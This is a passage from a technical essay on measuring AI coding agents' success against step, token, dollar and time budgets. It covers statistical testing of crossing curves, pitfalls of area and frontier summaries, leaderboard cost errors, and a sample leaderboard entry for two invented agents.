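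The right curve depends on who takes over the work. A best-so-far curve suits tasks with a reliable check, such as finding a password that opens a system, and safety tests, which measure the most an agent could do. Choosing between the other two curves is the same as choosing between stopped-state and completion-only scoring. Both agents in a comparison need the same kind of curve, because a best-so-far curve for Thorough and a submission curve for Quick could cross at a meaningless point.

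### Estimating the uncertainty

Each point on a curve is an average over a limited number of tasks, and another 100 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different curve. The bootstrap estimates how different. It treats the tasks at hand as a stand-in for all the tasks the evaluator could have used:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
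2. For each task drawn, keep all its results together, for both agents and at every budget.
3. Recalculate both curves, the gap between them and the crossing point.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results for any quantity is its 95% confidence interval.

Yang and colleagues used 2,000 such draws, and Shao and colleagues used 1,000.

The second step is the important one because the results at 20, 40 and 80 steps come from the same tasks and often the same runs. If the benchmark happens to contain many tasks that suit Thorough, all of Thorough's points are too high together. Resampling each point separately would treat the points as independent and make the curve look far more certain than it is.

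An evaluator who runs each of 100 tasks five times should also average the five results within each task before comparing the agents. Counting the runs as 500 separate tasks would exaggerate the evidence, since five runs on an easy bug give little information about how the agent does on other bugs.

Both agents also need to attempt the same tasks. Shao and colleagues compared four memory systems, but based one system's curve on 2,000 questions and the other three on 500. They warn that this is not a paired comparison.

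### Testing whether the curves cross

We can conclude that two agents' ranking reverses between two budgets only if one agent leads by more than chance would explain at the smaller budget and the other does at the larger budget. If one agent has a significant lead at one budget but the two nearly tie at the other, we can't tell whether the ranking ever reverses.

McNemar's test checks a lead at a single budget. It ignores the tasks that both agents solved and those that both failed, because these don't favor either agent. If the agents are equally good, each of the remaining tasks is equally likely to go either way. With q tasks solved only by Quick and t solved only by Thorough, the statistic is

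(q − t)² / (q + t)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. These are the counts for the two invented agents:

| Cap (steps) | Only Quick solves | Only Thorough solves | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 10 | 7.8 | 0.005 |
| 40 | 14 | 16 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 160 | 8 | 28 | 11.1 | 0.0009 |

At 20 steps, for example, the calculation is 17² / 37 = 7.8. Quick's lead at 20 steps and Thorough's lead at 160 are both significant, so the ranking does reverse. At 40 steps, the difference between the agents is not significant.

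#### Correcting for many budgets

An evaluator who tests every budget on a curve has many chances to mistake luck for a real lead. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The invented agents ran at five budgets, so Quick's p-value at 20 steps becomes 0.026 and Thorough's at 160 becomes 0.004, both still below 0.05.

If the evaluator had chosen budgets of 20 and 160 steps before seeing any results, no correction would be necessary, because claiming an inversion requires both tests to be significant, and that already makes a false alarm unlikely. Choosing two budgets in advance is therefore an easy way to make a small benchmark more informative.

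Guedes de Souza and Panisson ran McNemar's test separately at each cap and don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons. After a correction across the twelve comparisons they print, only Llama 8B's lead on the science questions at 512 tokens loses significance, with p rising from 0.03 to 0.39. The reversal on grade-school math remains clearly significant.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here, because errors at neighboring points on a curve tend to be correlated. The bootstrap can account for this. In each draw, the evaluator records the largest error across all budgets in the gap between the curves, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these values sets the width of a band around the whole gap. One agent leads wherever the band excludes zero, and no further correction is needed.

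#### Locating the crossing point

It is easier to tell that two curves cross than to tell where. The best estimate is that Quick and Thorough cross at about 37 steps, but the gap between them has a standard error of five to six tasks, so a lead of less than about 11 tasks could be luck.

Quick's lead shrinks to 11 tasks at about 25 steps, and Thorough's grows to 11 at about 65. The crossing point could plausibly be anywhere between those two budgets. A reader with a budget of 20 steps can choose Quick and one with 160 can choose Thorough, but the data aren't enough to choose between them at 40.

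Measuring at more caps between 20 and 80 steps would hardly narrow the interval, since those measurements would reuse the same 100 tasks. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many tasks.

The crossing point also depends on the mix of tasks. Hoos and Stützle found that restarting a program at any particular time made no difference on individual problems, yet their average curve over 100 problems suggested that the best time to restart was after about 750 steps. The apparent best time came from giving up on hard problems to save time for easy ones. The average curves of Quick and Thorough may likewise cross at 37 steps even if the agents' curves cross much earlier on short bugs and much later on long ones. With enough tasks, an evaluator can draw separate curves for each group.

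#### How much pairing helps

Comparing two agents on the same tasks reduces the noise in the gap between their scores, because a hard task tends to lower both. For Quick and Thorough at 20 steps, the standard error of the gap is 5.8 tasks with pairing, and would be 6.6 if each agent had attempted its own set of 100. Pairing improves precision about as much as adding 26% more tasks would, which is useful but modest.

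Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed much more when both results come from the same recording. One rule that Yang and colleagues studied ends a run once the agent's tests have passed twice on the same patch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change in the solve rate, they would need 56 tasks if they compared runs stopped by this rule with the full versions of the same runs. Comparing a retrained agent with the original requires separate runs and would take 1,184 tasks, more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Both figures assume two runs per task.

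The gain is so large because stopping early leaves most results unchanged. If the agent submits the same patch either way, the difference for that task is exactly zero. The gain shrinks when the stopping rule changes more results. In SWE-agent, where the agent changed its patch after the stopping point in 40% of the stopped runs, sharing recordings helped as much as running four times as many tasks. For one model in mini-SWE-agent, it helped as much as running 60 times as many.

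Even this precision was not enough to show that the stopping rule kept the loss in solve rate within two points, the limit that Yang and colleagues had set in advance. In a planned replication on 386 new runs, the rule cut costs by 23% and lowered the solve rate by an estimated 1.0 point, but the confidence interval extended past the two-point limit.

The 56-task figure doesn't apply to a comparison of Quick and Thorough. They are different agents, so they can't share a recording, and luck in each agent's runs adds noise. Running each task more often reduces that noise. With eight runs per task instead of two, Yang and colleagues would need 296 tasks to compare the retrained agent with the original. This helps an evaluator who is short of tasks, but the total number of runs is the same as with two runs per task.

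The larger gain in precision does apply to comparisons between two points on one agent's curve. Thorough solves 50 tasks by step 40 and 65 by step 80. If both figures come from the same recordings and count submitted fixes, the second includes all 50 tasks from the first. The standard error of the 15-task increase is then 3.6 tasks, compared with 6.9 for two separate experiments. Evaluators therefore need far fewer tasks to tell whether one agent's curve is still rising than to tell which of two agents is ahead.

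## Choosing an agent from the curves and publishing them

A team that knows its step budget can choose the agent whose curve is highest at that budget. On the second set of invented tasks, that is Quick for 20 steps (42 tasks solved, against Thorough's 25) and Thorough for 160 steps (70, against Quick's 50).

At 40 steps, Thorough solves 50 of the 100 tasks and Quick solves 48. That difference could easily be chance, so price is a better guide. At the earlier prices of $0.02 a step for Quick and $0.05 for Thorough, and with run lengths estimated as before, running all 100 tasks costs about $57 with Quick and $173 with Thorough. Even if Thorough's lead is real, the two extra tasks it solves cost about $58 each.

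### When the budget varies

Many teams have several budgets. They may allow 20 steps for a routine bug and 160 for one that blocks a release. The natural score for such a team is an average of the curve, weighted by how often each budget occurs:

weighted score = sum of w(b) × S(b)

Here w(b) is the share of tasks with budget b, and S(b) is the percentage of tasks the agent solves with that budget. The table shows two teams with opposite needs.

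| Share of tasks with 20, 40 and 160 steps | Quick | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 44.6 | 37.0 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 48.6 | 59.5 |

Quick's first score, for example, is 0.6 × 42 + 0.3 × 48 + 0.1 × 50 = 44.6. The first team should choose Quick, and the second should choose Thorough.

A team that is unsure of its weights can calculate at what point its choice would change. If every task has a budget of either 20 or 160 steps, Quick gains 17 points on the 20-step tasks and loses 20 on the 160-step tasks. Quick is therefore the better choice when more than 20/37, or 54%, of the tasks have the smaller budget. A team that expects about 80% of its tasks to have that budget doesn't need a better estimate.

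A team that knows each task's budget in advance can also use both agents. Giving Quick the 20-step tasks and Thorough the rest raises the first team's score from 44.6 to 47.2 and the second's from 59.5 to 61.2. These gains may be too small to justify maintaining two agents.

This assumes that tasks given small budgets are similar to those given large ones. If a team gives 20 steps to easy bugs and 160 to hard ones, it should plot separate curves for easy and hard bugs and weight them.

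### What a single number hides

The main objection to publishing curves is that readers want one number. This is reasonable, since a long list of agents is easy to sort by score but very hard to compare as overlapping lines on a chart. The usual compromise is to report the curve's average height, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of the budget range.

The calculation averages the two scores at the ends of each interval and weights each average by the interval's share of the axis.

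| Steps | Quick, average | Thorough, average | Share of linear axis | Share of log axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 36.0 | 15.0 | 6.7% | 25% |
| 20–40 | 45.0 | 37.5 | 13.3% | 25% |
| 40–80 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 26.7% | 25% |
| 80–160 | 50.0 | 67.5 | 53.3% | 25% |

On a linear axis, the areas are

- Quick: (36 × 10 + 45 × 20 + 49 × 40 + 50 × 80) / 150 = 48.1
- Thorough: (15 × 10 + 37.5 × 20 + 57.5 × 40 + 67.5 × 80) / 150 = 57.3

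On a logarithmic axis, each doubling has the same width, so the areas are

- Quick: (36 + 45 + 49 + 50) / 4 = 45.0
- Thorough: (15 + 37.5 + 57.5 + 67.5) / 4 = 44.4

On the same data, Thorough has a clearly larger area under the curve with a linear axis, and Quick has a slightly larger one with a logarithmic axis. The area is a weighted score whose weights nobody chose; they follow from the axis scale. A linear axis weights the scores as if every number of steps from 10 to 160 were equally likely, which puts over half the weight above 80 steps. A logarithmic axis weights them as if every doubling were equally likely.

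The areas also depend on the range of step budgets. If neither agent solves anything more after 160 steps, extending the logarithmic axis to 320 changes the areas to 46.0 for Quick and 49.5 for Thorough, so Thorough has the larger area on both axes.

#### Areas in published work

Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Effi*, ranked coding systems by area. They plotted the share of tasks solved against the resources used per task, up to 2 million tokens, $1 or 30 minutes. Their description corresponds to

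area = (1/B) × ∫ S(x) dx, from x = 0 to B

where B is the largest budget on the axis and S(x) is the share of tasks the system solves using at most x. Each solved task adds to the curve from the point where the system solved it, so it earns a credit of 1 − x/B. A task solved with half the maximum budget counts half.

The table compares two of their systems, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, running the model Qwen3-32B on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Both follow a largely fixed procedure, so they have less freedom than most agents.

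| | Agentless | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 48% | 38% |
| Area, up to 2 million tokens | 46.7 | 37.1 |
| Area, up to $1 | 47.1 | 37.0 |
| Area, up to 30 minutes of processor time | 30.3 | 37.9 |

Agentless leads when the budget is measured in tokens or dollars but trails when it is measured in processor time. It writes many candidate fixes and runs tests on them, which uses few tokens but a lot of local processor time.

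The token area hardly measures efficiency here because the token axis is so long. Agentless used about 54,000 tokens on an average solved task, under 3% of the 2 million allowed, so each success earned about 97% of full credit on average. The area is therefore almost the same as the share of tasks solved.

Cai, Ning and Liu (2025), in *AgentBalance*, reported both an area and scores at particular budgets for systems in which several models work together. When a budget B fell between two measured costs, b₁ and b₂, they interpolated between the success rates p₁ and p₂:

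P(B) = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) × (B − b₁) / (b₂ − b₁)

Their area is the integral of P from zero to a maximum cost shared by all the systems, without dividing by that maximum. Here are the results for their system and a rival, G-Designer, on the HumanEval programming problems, with budgets for the whole test.

| Budget | AgentBalance | G-Designer |
|---|---|---|
| $0.03 | 87.94% | 86.90% |
| $0.04 | 89.13% | 87.64% |
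| $0.12 | 92.20% | 90.73% |
| $0.60 | 95.46% | 95.52% |
| Area | 1.880 | 1.885 |

AgentBalance leads at three of the four budgets but has the smaller area under its curve. A success rate can't exceed 1, so an area of 1.885 requires an axis at least $1.885 long. The three budgets where AgentBalance leads are in roughly the first 6% of that axis, and over two thirds of it lies beyond the largest budget in the table. The difference in area is tiny and may be noise, but even if it's real, it shouldn't affect the choice of a reader with 12 cents to spend.

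#### Efficiency weights and win rates

Another approach is to score each success by how directly the agent reached it. The OSWorld-Human study weights each success by the number of steps a person needs divided by the number the agent took. Suppose a person would need 10 steps for each of the 100 invented tasks. With a cap of 160 steps, this weighting lowers Thorough's score from 70 to 23.4 and Quick's from 50 to 37.8, which puts Quick ahead.

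This score is useful for finding agents that waste steps. It is a poor way to choose an agent when the step budget is large, because a fix at step 80 of an allowed 160 is as good to the user as one at step 10.

A third kind of summary counts how often an agent comes first. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared eleven ways of rewarding agents in training, ten of which took the budget into account. The agents saw their total and remaining budget on every turn. At each budget b, the researchers measured

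U(b) = average of R × 1[C ≤ b]

R is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it did not, C is what the agent spent, and the last factor is 1 only if the agent stayed within its budget. Three summaries of the results for the ten budget-based rewards, all averaged over eight experiments, each had a different winner.

| Training reward | Came first | Within 2 points of the best | Average gap to the best (points) |
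|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid-Gate | 20.1% | 36.9% | 3.82 |
| Gate | 12.4% | 39.8% | 3.33 |
| Dual | 10.8% | 38.8% | 2.92 |

Gate rewards only success within the budget. Sigmoid-Gate subtracts a penalty that grows smoothly as the agent goes further over budget, and Dual penalizes both how often and how far the agent exceeds it.

Quick and Thorough show how these measures can disagree. Thorough comes first at three of the five caps and Quick at two. Each is within two tasks of the best score at three caps. Quick has the smaller average gap, 7.4 tasks to Thorough's 8.4, because it trails by less at the caps where it is behind. The win count also depends on which caps the evaluator picked. Adding a 5-step cap, where Quick would almost certainly lead, would give each agent three wins.

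A leaderboard with only one score column should sort by the score at a stated budget, or by a weighted score with stated weights. An interactive page could let readers enter their own weights.

### Budget curves and cost–accuracy frontiers

Many leaderboards already plot performance against cost, following the 2024 argument for controlling cost. Each agent is one point, placed by its score and average cost. A line called the Pareto frontier joins the agents whose scores no cheaper agent matches or beats.

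A frontier chart shows many agents, each at its average spending under one set of limits. It looks like a budget curve, which shows one agent under many caps.

The average number of steps doesn't show how many tasks an agent would solve under a tighter cap, because it doesn't record when the successes came. For example, two agents that each solve 50 of 100 tasks and average 80 steps per task share a point on the chart. The first might take 10 steps on each task it solves and 150 on each task it fails, while the second takes 80 steps on every task. With a 40-step cap, the first would still solve 50 tasks and the second would solve none.

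Here are the costs for Quick and Thorough under the assumptions used earlier.

| Cap (steps) | Quick solves | Quick's average cost | Thorough solves | Thorough's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 | $0.34 | 25 | $0.98 |
| 40 | 48 | $0.57 | 50 | $1.73 |
| 80 | 50 | $0.99 | 65 | $2.73 |
| 160 | 50 | $1.79 | 70 | $4.13 |

A leaderboard with a 160-step cap would show only the last row. A buyer who can spend at most $4 on any task could run Thorough for 80 steps and solve 65 tasks, 15 more than Quick can solve at any price, but would rule Thorough out after seeing its average of $4.13. A buyer with 50 cents per task could run Quick for 25 steps and solve about 44 tasks, but would conclude from the leaderboard that both agents are too expensive.

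Drawing a trend through the points is also risky. *BeyondSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on more than single-repository bug fixes, plots many combinations of model and harness by token use. The trend line rises at first and then flattens or declines. This is good evidence that agents that use more tokens aren't reliably better. It gives little evidence about whether any one agent would do better or worse with a larger cap, because the points differ in model and harness as well as in tokens.

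Frontiers are useful for working out how to get the most from a total budget. A team with $296 for 100 tasks could randomly assign half of them to Quick and half to Thorough, both with 160-step caps, and expect to solve about 60. Mixing agents doesn't help with a spending limit on each task, because half the tasks would still go to an agent that may spend up to $8 on each.

### What leaderboards publish now

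Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, aimed to make cost a standard part of agent evaluation. Their first release covered nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The leaderboard shows each agent's accuracy with its cost in dollars and in tokens, and draws a frontier for each measure of cost. They used the convex hull, the outer boundary formed by straight lines between points, because a user can reach any point on those lines by choosing between agents at random.

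The frontiers showed that higher spending often did not improve accuracy. The most expensive model was on the dollar frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On a web navigation test, one agent cost $171 to run and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

The two frontiers also differed. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier in one. Kapoor and colleagues left out waiting time, because running hundreds of tasks at once triggers providers' rate limits and causes delays that an ordinary user wouldn't see.

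Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* is more current and lists average running time per task, along with average cost and tokens. It separates cached from uncached input and plots its index against each resource. The index, in version 2.1 since November 2026, averages three benchmarks with 322 tasks in total and three attempts at each task. Different reasoning settings of the same agent have separate rows.

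According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an attempt that exceeds the task's time limit scores zero. Every score therefore depends on the time limit, but the site doesn't publish scores at shorter or longer limits. The averages also don't show how many attempts ran out of time, or whether an agent's successes came early or late.

The effect of the missing information can be large. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of all failed attempts on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in the Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code. The paper also tested some agents with up to 32 times the normal time limit. With the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in Terminus-2, but the longer limit closed the gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, a gap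 of 30 points shrank to 5. Codex's lead came mostly from speed, which matters only to users with a deadline.

Buchanan and colleagues also published curves of success against time and output tokens for six combinations of model and harness. They counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, so these curves are higher than ones based on single attempts.

#### The cost of measuring curves

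A curve costs more than a single score if the evaluator has to raise the step cap to draw it. Scoring Quick and Thorough at 40 steps costs about $230 in total, and recording their runs up to 160 steps costs about $591, or 2.6 times as much. Most of the extra money goes to long runs, which for Quick add only two solved tasks.

A leaderboard that already uses a high cap can plot the part of the curve below it with almost no extra work. If the agents don't know the cap, a completion-only curve requires knowing only whether the agent solved the task in each run and how much of the budget it had used when it submitted. Fan and colleagues built their curves from this kind of record. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes its complete logs, so outsiders could do the same for many of its agents.

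### How far to trust the published numbers

In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), Srinivasan and Menzies used those logs to check whether the leaderboard gives a buyer enough evidence to choose an agent. They extracted 58,197 results, each for one agent on one task, and recalculated the costs from the token counts.

#### Costs

The published cost was usually close to the recalculated cost, with a median ratio of 1.00. But one run in twenty was off by a factor of about five or more. The worst was off by a factor of 11.7, with a published cost of $489.29 and a recalculated cost of $41.76. Based on the logs, the original calculation seems to have counted cached tokens twice. An error of this size would move an agent from the cheap end of a chart to the expensive end.

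Old prices caused another group of errors. Sixteen runs of OpenAI's o3 used its launch price, which was five times the later one. A price change stretches or shrinks an agent's curve along the dollar axis but does not change its step curve. Dollar curves therefore go out of date, although an evaluator can reprice them from saved token counts.

For example, suppose Thorough's price falls by 80%, as o3's did, from 5 cents a step to 1 cent. A budget of 50 cents then buys 50 steps instead of 10, and Thorough solves about 55 tasks instead of 5. Quick still solves 44, so Thorough becomes the better agent at 50 cents without anyone running a new test. A leaderboard should therefore recalculate its dollar curves when prices change.

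Cache discounts need similar care. Artificial Analysis combines each run's token counts with a current measurement of how often the provider reuses stored text for that model, rather than the reuse rate during the test. This gives a better estimate of what a typical user would pay, but it may differ from what the evaluation cost.

#### Gaps in accuracy

Srinivasan and Menzies also tested which differences in accuracy were larger than chance would explain. Across seven benchmarks, they compared each agent on the frontier with the next more expensive one. Only 8 of the 35 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain. On a short version of SWE-bench Verified, they found a statistically significant difference in 60% of all pairs of runs.

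The most accurate run on that benchmark cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer of the 48 tasks, a gap of 14.6 percentage points that was not statistically significant. The two agents may still differ in accuracy, but 48 tasks are too few to show whether the more expensive one is worth five times the price.

The limit comes from simple arithmetic. If two agents differ on m tasks and the same agent wins all of them, the exact form of McNemar's test gives

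p = 2 × (1/2)^m

This falls below 0.05 only when m is at least 6. With 48 tasks, a lead smaller than 6/48 (12.5 points) is therefore never significant. In practice, each agent solves some tasks that the other fails, and Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that the true gap must be about 21 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The same limit applies at every point on a budget curve. Curves from a 50-task leaderboard can look smooth and cross several times without any of the crossings being real. On USACO, a set of 307 programming-contest problems, all four steps along the frontier were significant.

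### Choosing among many agents on a small evaluation budget

A team comparing 30 agents on its own tasks may not be able to afford full curves for all of them. Successive halving reduces spending on the weak candidates. In each round, the team splits a fixed budget equally among the remaining agents, runs them on tasks, and drops the half with the lowest scores. With eight agents and $80 per round, each agent gets $10 in the first round, the best four get $20 each in the second, and the best two get $40 each in the third.

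Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this method with the recorded results. Testing all 34 SWE-bench runs on all 48 tasks cost $5,400. Successive halving needed $354, or 6.6% of that, to choose an acceptable agent 80% of the time. An agent was acceptable if it was affordable and its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best affordable agent.

That standard is lenient on a small benchmark, where many agents can't be told apart. With 25% of the full cost to spend, the method picked the most accurate affordable agent 60.5% of the time on SWE-bench. On average, its choices were only 1.4 points less accurate than the best.

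The 6.6% also depends on knowing each task's cost before running it, which a real team can't do. Without that knowledge, successive halving was still the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks, but other methods were cheaper on the other three. A team should expect savings, but perhaps smaller ones.

The affordability limit in this study applied to an agent's total cost over the whole benchmark, not to each task. A team that will cap every task should run the trials with that cap, or cut the recorded runs off at that cap, before it eliminates any agent. To save money in the early rounds, it should use fewer tasks rather than shorter runs, because a first round with only 20 steps per task would eliminate agents like Thorough that do best with 160.

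The early tasks should be a random sample. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty can make accuracy differences easier to see, but it gave cost estimates about 20% too low on SWE-bench. The hardest tasks cost $4.38 per attempt on average, compared with $2.59 for medium ones.

### Tuning to the published budgets

If a leaderboard reports scores at 20, 40 and 160 steps, developers may tune their agents to those three budgets. A single cap gives them an even stronger incentive to do this, because only the score at that cap counts. The small reasoning model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained with an 8k-token cap would look excellent on a leaderboard that used that cap. Only a curve would show its loss of accuracy at 64k tokens.

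A silent cap makes tuning harder because the same run supplies every point on the curve. A developer can't make the agent hurry at 20 steps without also affecting its result at 160. With a disclosed cap, an agent can change its approach to suit each budget. This is useful if it works at every budget, which the evaluator can check by testing unannounced ones. Lamb and colleagues tested their trained agents this way, and the stronger ones kept their advantage at budgets they had not seen in training.

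Developers might also enter a different version of the agent for each budget. The leaderboard should then give each version its own curve, as Artificial Analysis gives each reasoning setting its own row.

### A specimen entry

A leaderboard entry has to describe the test as well as the result. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* is a good model for the technical part of that description. It reports that every run had 8 processors and 16 GB of memory, that the agent and the grader each had 100 minutes per task, and that the containers blocked access to GitHub, where an agent could find the original fixes.

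The entry should also state the benchmark's version. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and retested 19 agents. Scores changed by up to 12 points, and agents moved by up to three places in the ranking. On the curves with extended limits, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks after the repairs and overtook GPT-5.4.

Averages aren't enough for costs and waiting times. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the cost per successful task and the 95th percentile of running time, which is the time within which 95% of runs finish. For 100 runs sorted from fastest to slowest, it is the running time of the 95th.

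The entry below applies these recommendations to Quick and Thorough. All the details are invented, and the cost and time figures use the same simplifying assumptions as before.

| Conditions | |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 100 Python bug fixes, version 2.0, tested December 2026 |
| Harness | The same for both agents, version 1.4, default settings |
| Step | One model call and the action it requests |
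| Cap | 160 steps, not disclosed to the agent |
| Other limits | 8 processors, 16 GB of memory, 10 minutes per command, no access to GitHub |
| Scoring | Completion-only, graded in a fresh container |
| Attempts | One per task, none repeated or excluded |
| Prices per million tokens | $2 uncached input, $0.20 cached input, $10 output, on December 1, 2026 |

| Results | Quick | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
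| Solved within 10 steps | 30 | 5 |
| Solved within 20 steps | 42 | 25 |
| Solved within 40 steps | 48 | 50 |
| Solved within 80 steps | 50 | 65 |
| Solved within 160 steps (95% interval) | 50 (40–60) | 70 (61–79) |
| Growth at the cap, points per tenfold increase | 0 | 16.6 |
| Runs ended by the cap | 50 | 30 |
| Of those, runs with a correct but unsubmitted fix | 1 | 3 |
| Tokens per step: uncached, cached, output | 2,000, 60,000, 400 | 4,000, 160,000, 1,000 |
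| Average cost per task | $1.79 | $4.13 |
| Cost per solved task | $3.58 | $5.89 |
| Time per task, median | 40 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Time per task, 95th percentile | 80 minutes | 27 minutes |

| Comparison | |
|---|---|
| Where the curves cross, in steps | About 37, plausibly anywhere from 25 to 65 |
| Where they cross, in dollars per task | About $2.00 |
| Where they cross, in minutes per task | Not above 5 minutes, where Thorough leads |
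| Quick's lead at 20 steps | 17 tasks, p = 0.026 after correction for five budgets |
| Thorough's lead at 160 steps | 20 tasks, p = 0.004 after correction |

The leaderboard's main page can show the chart and one score at a stated budget, and link to these tables. The leaderboard should also offer a file with one line per run, giving the task, the result, and the steps, tokens and time used up to submission. A reader with a budget of 30 steps, $1.50, or a combination of the two can then calculate the score at that budget.
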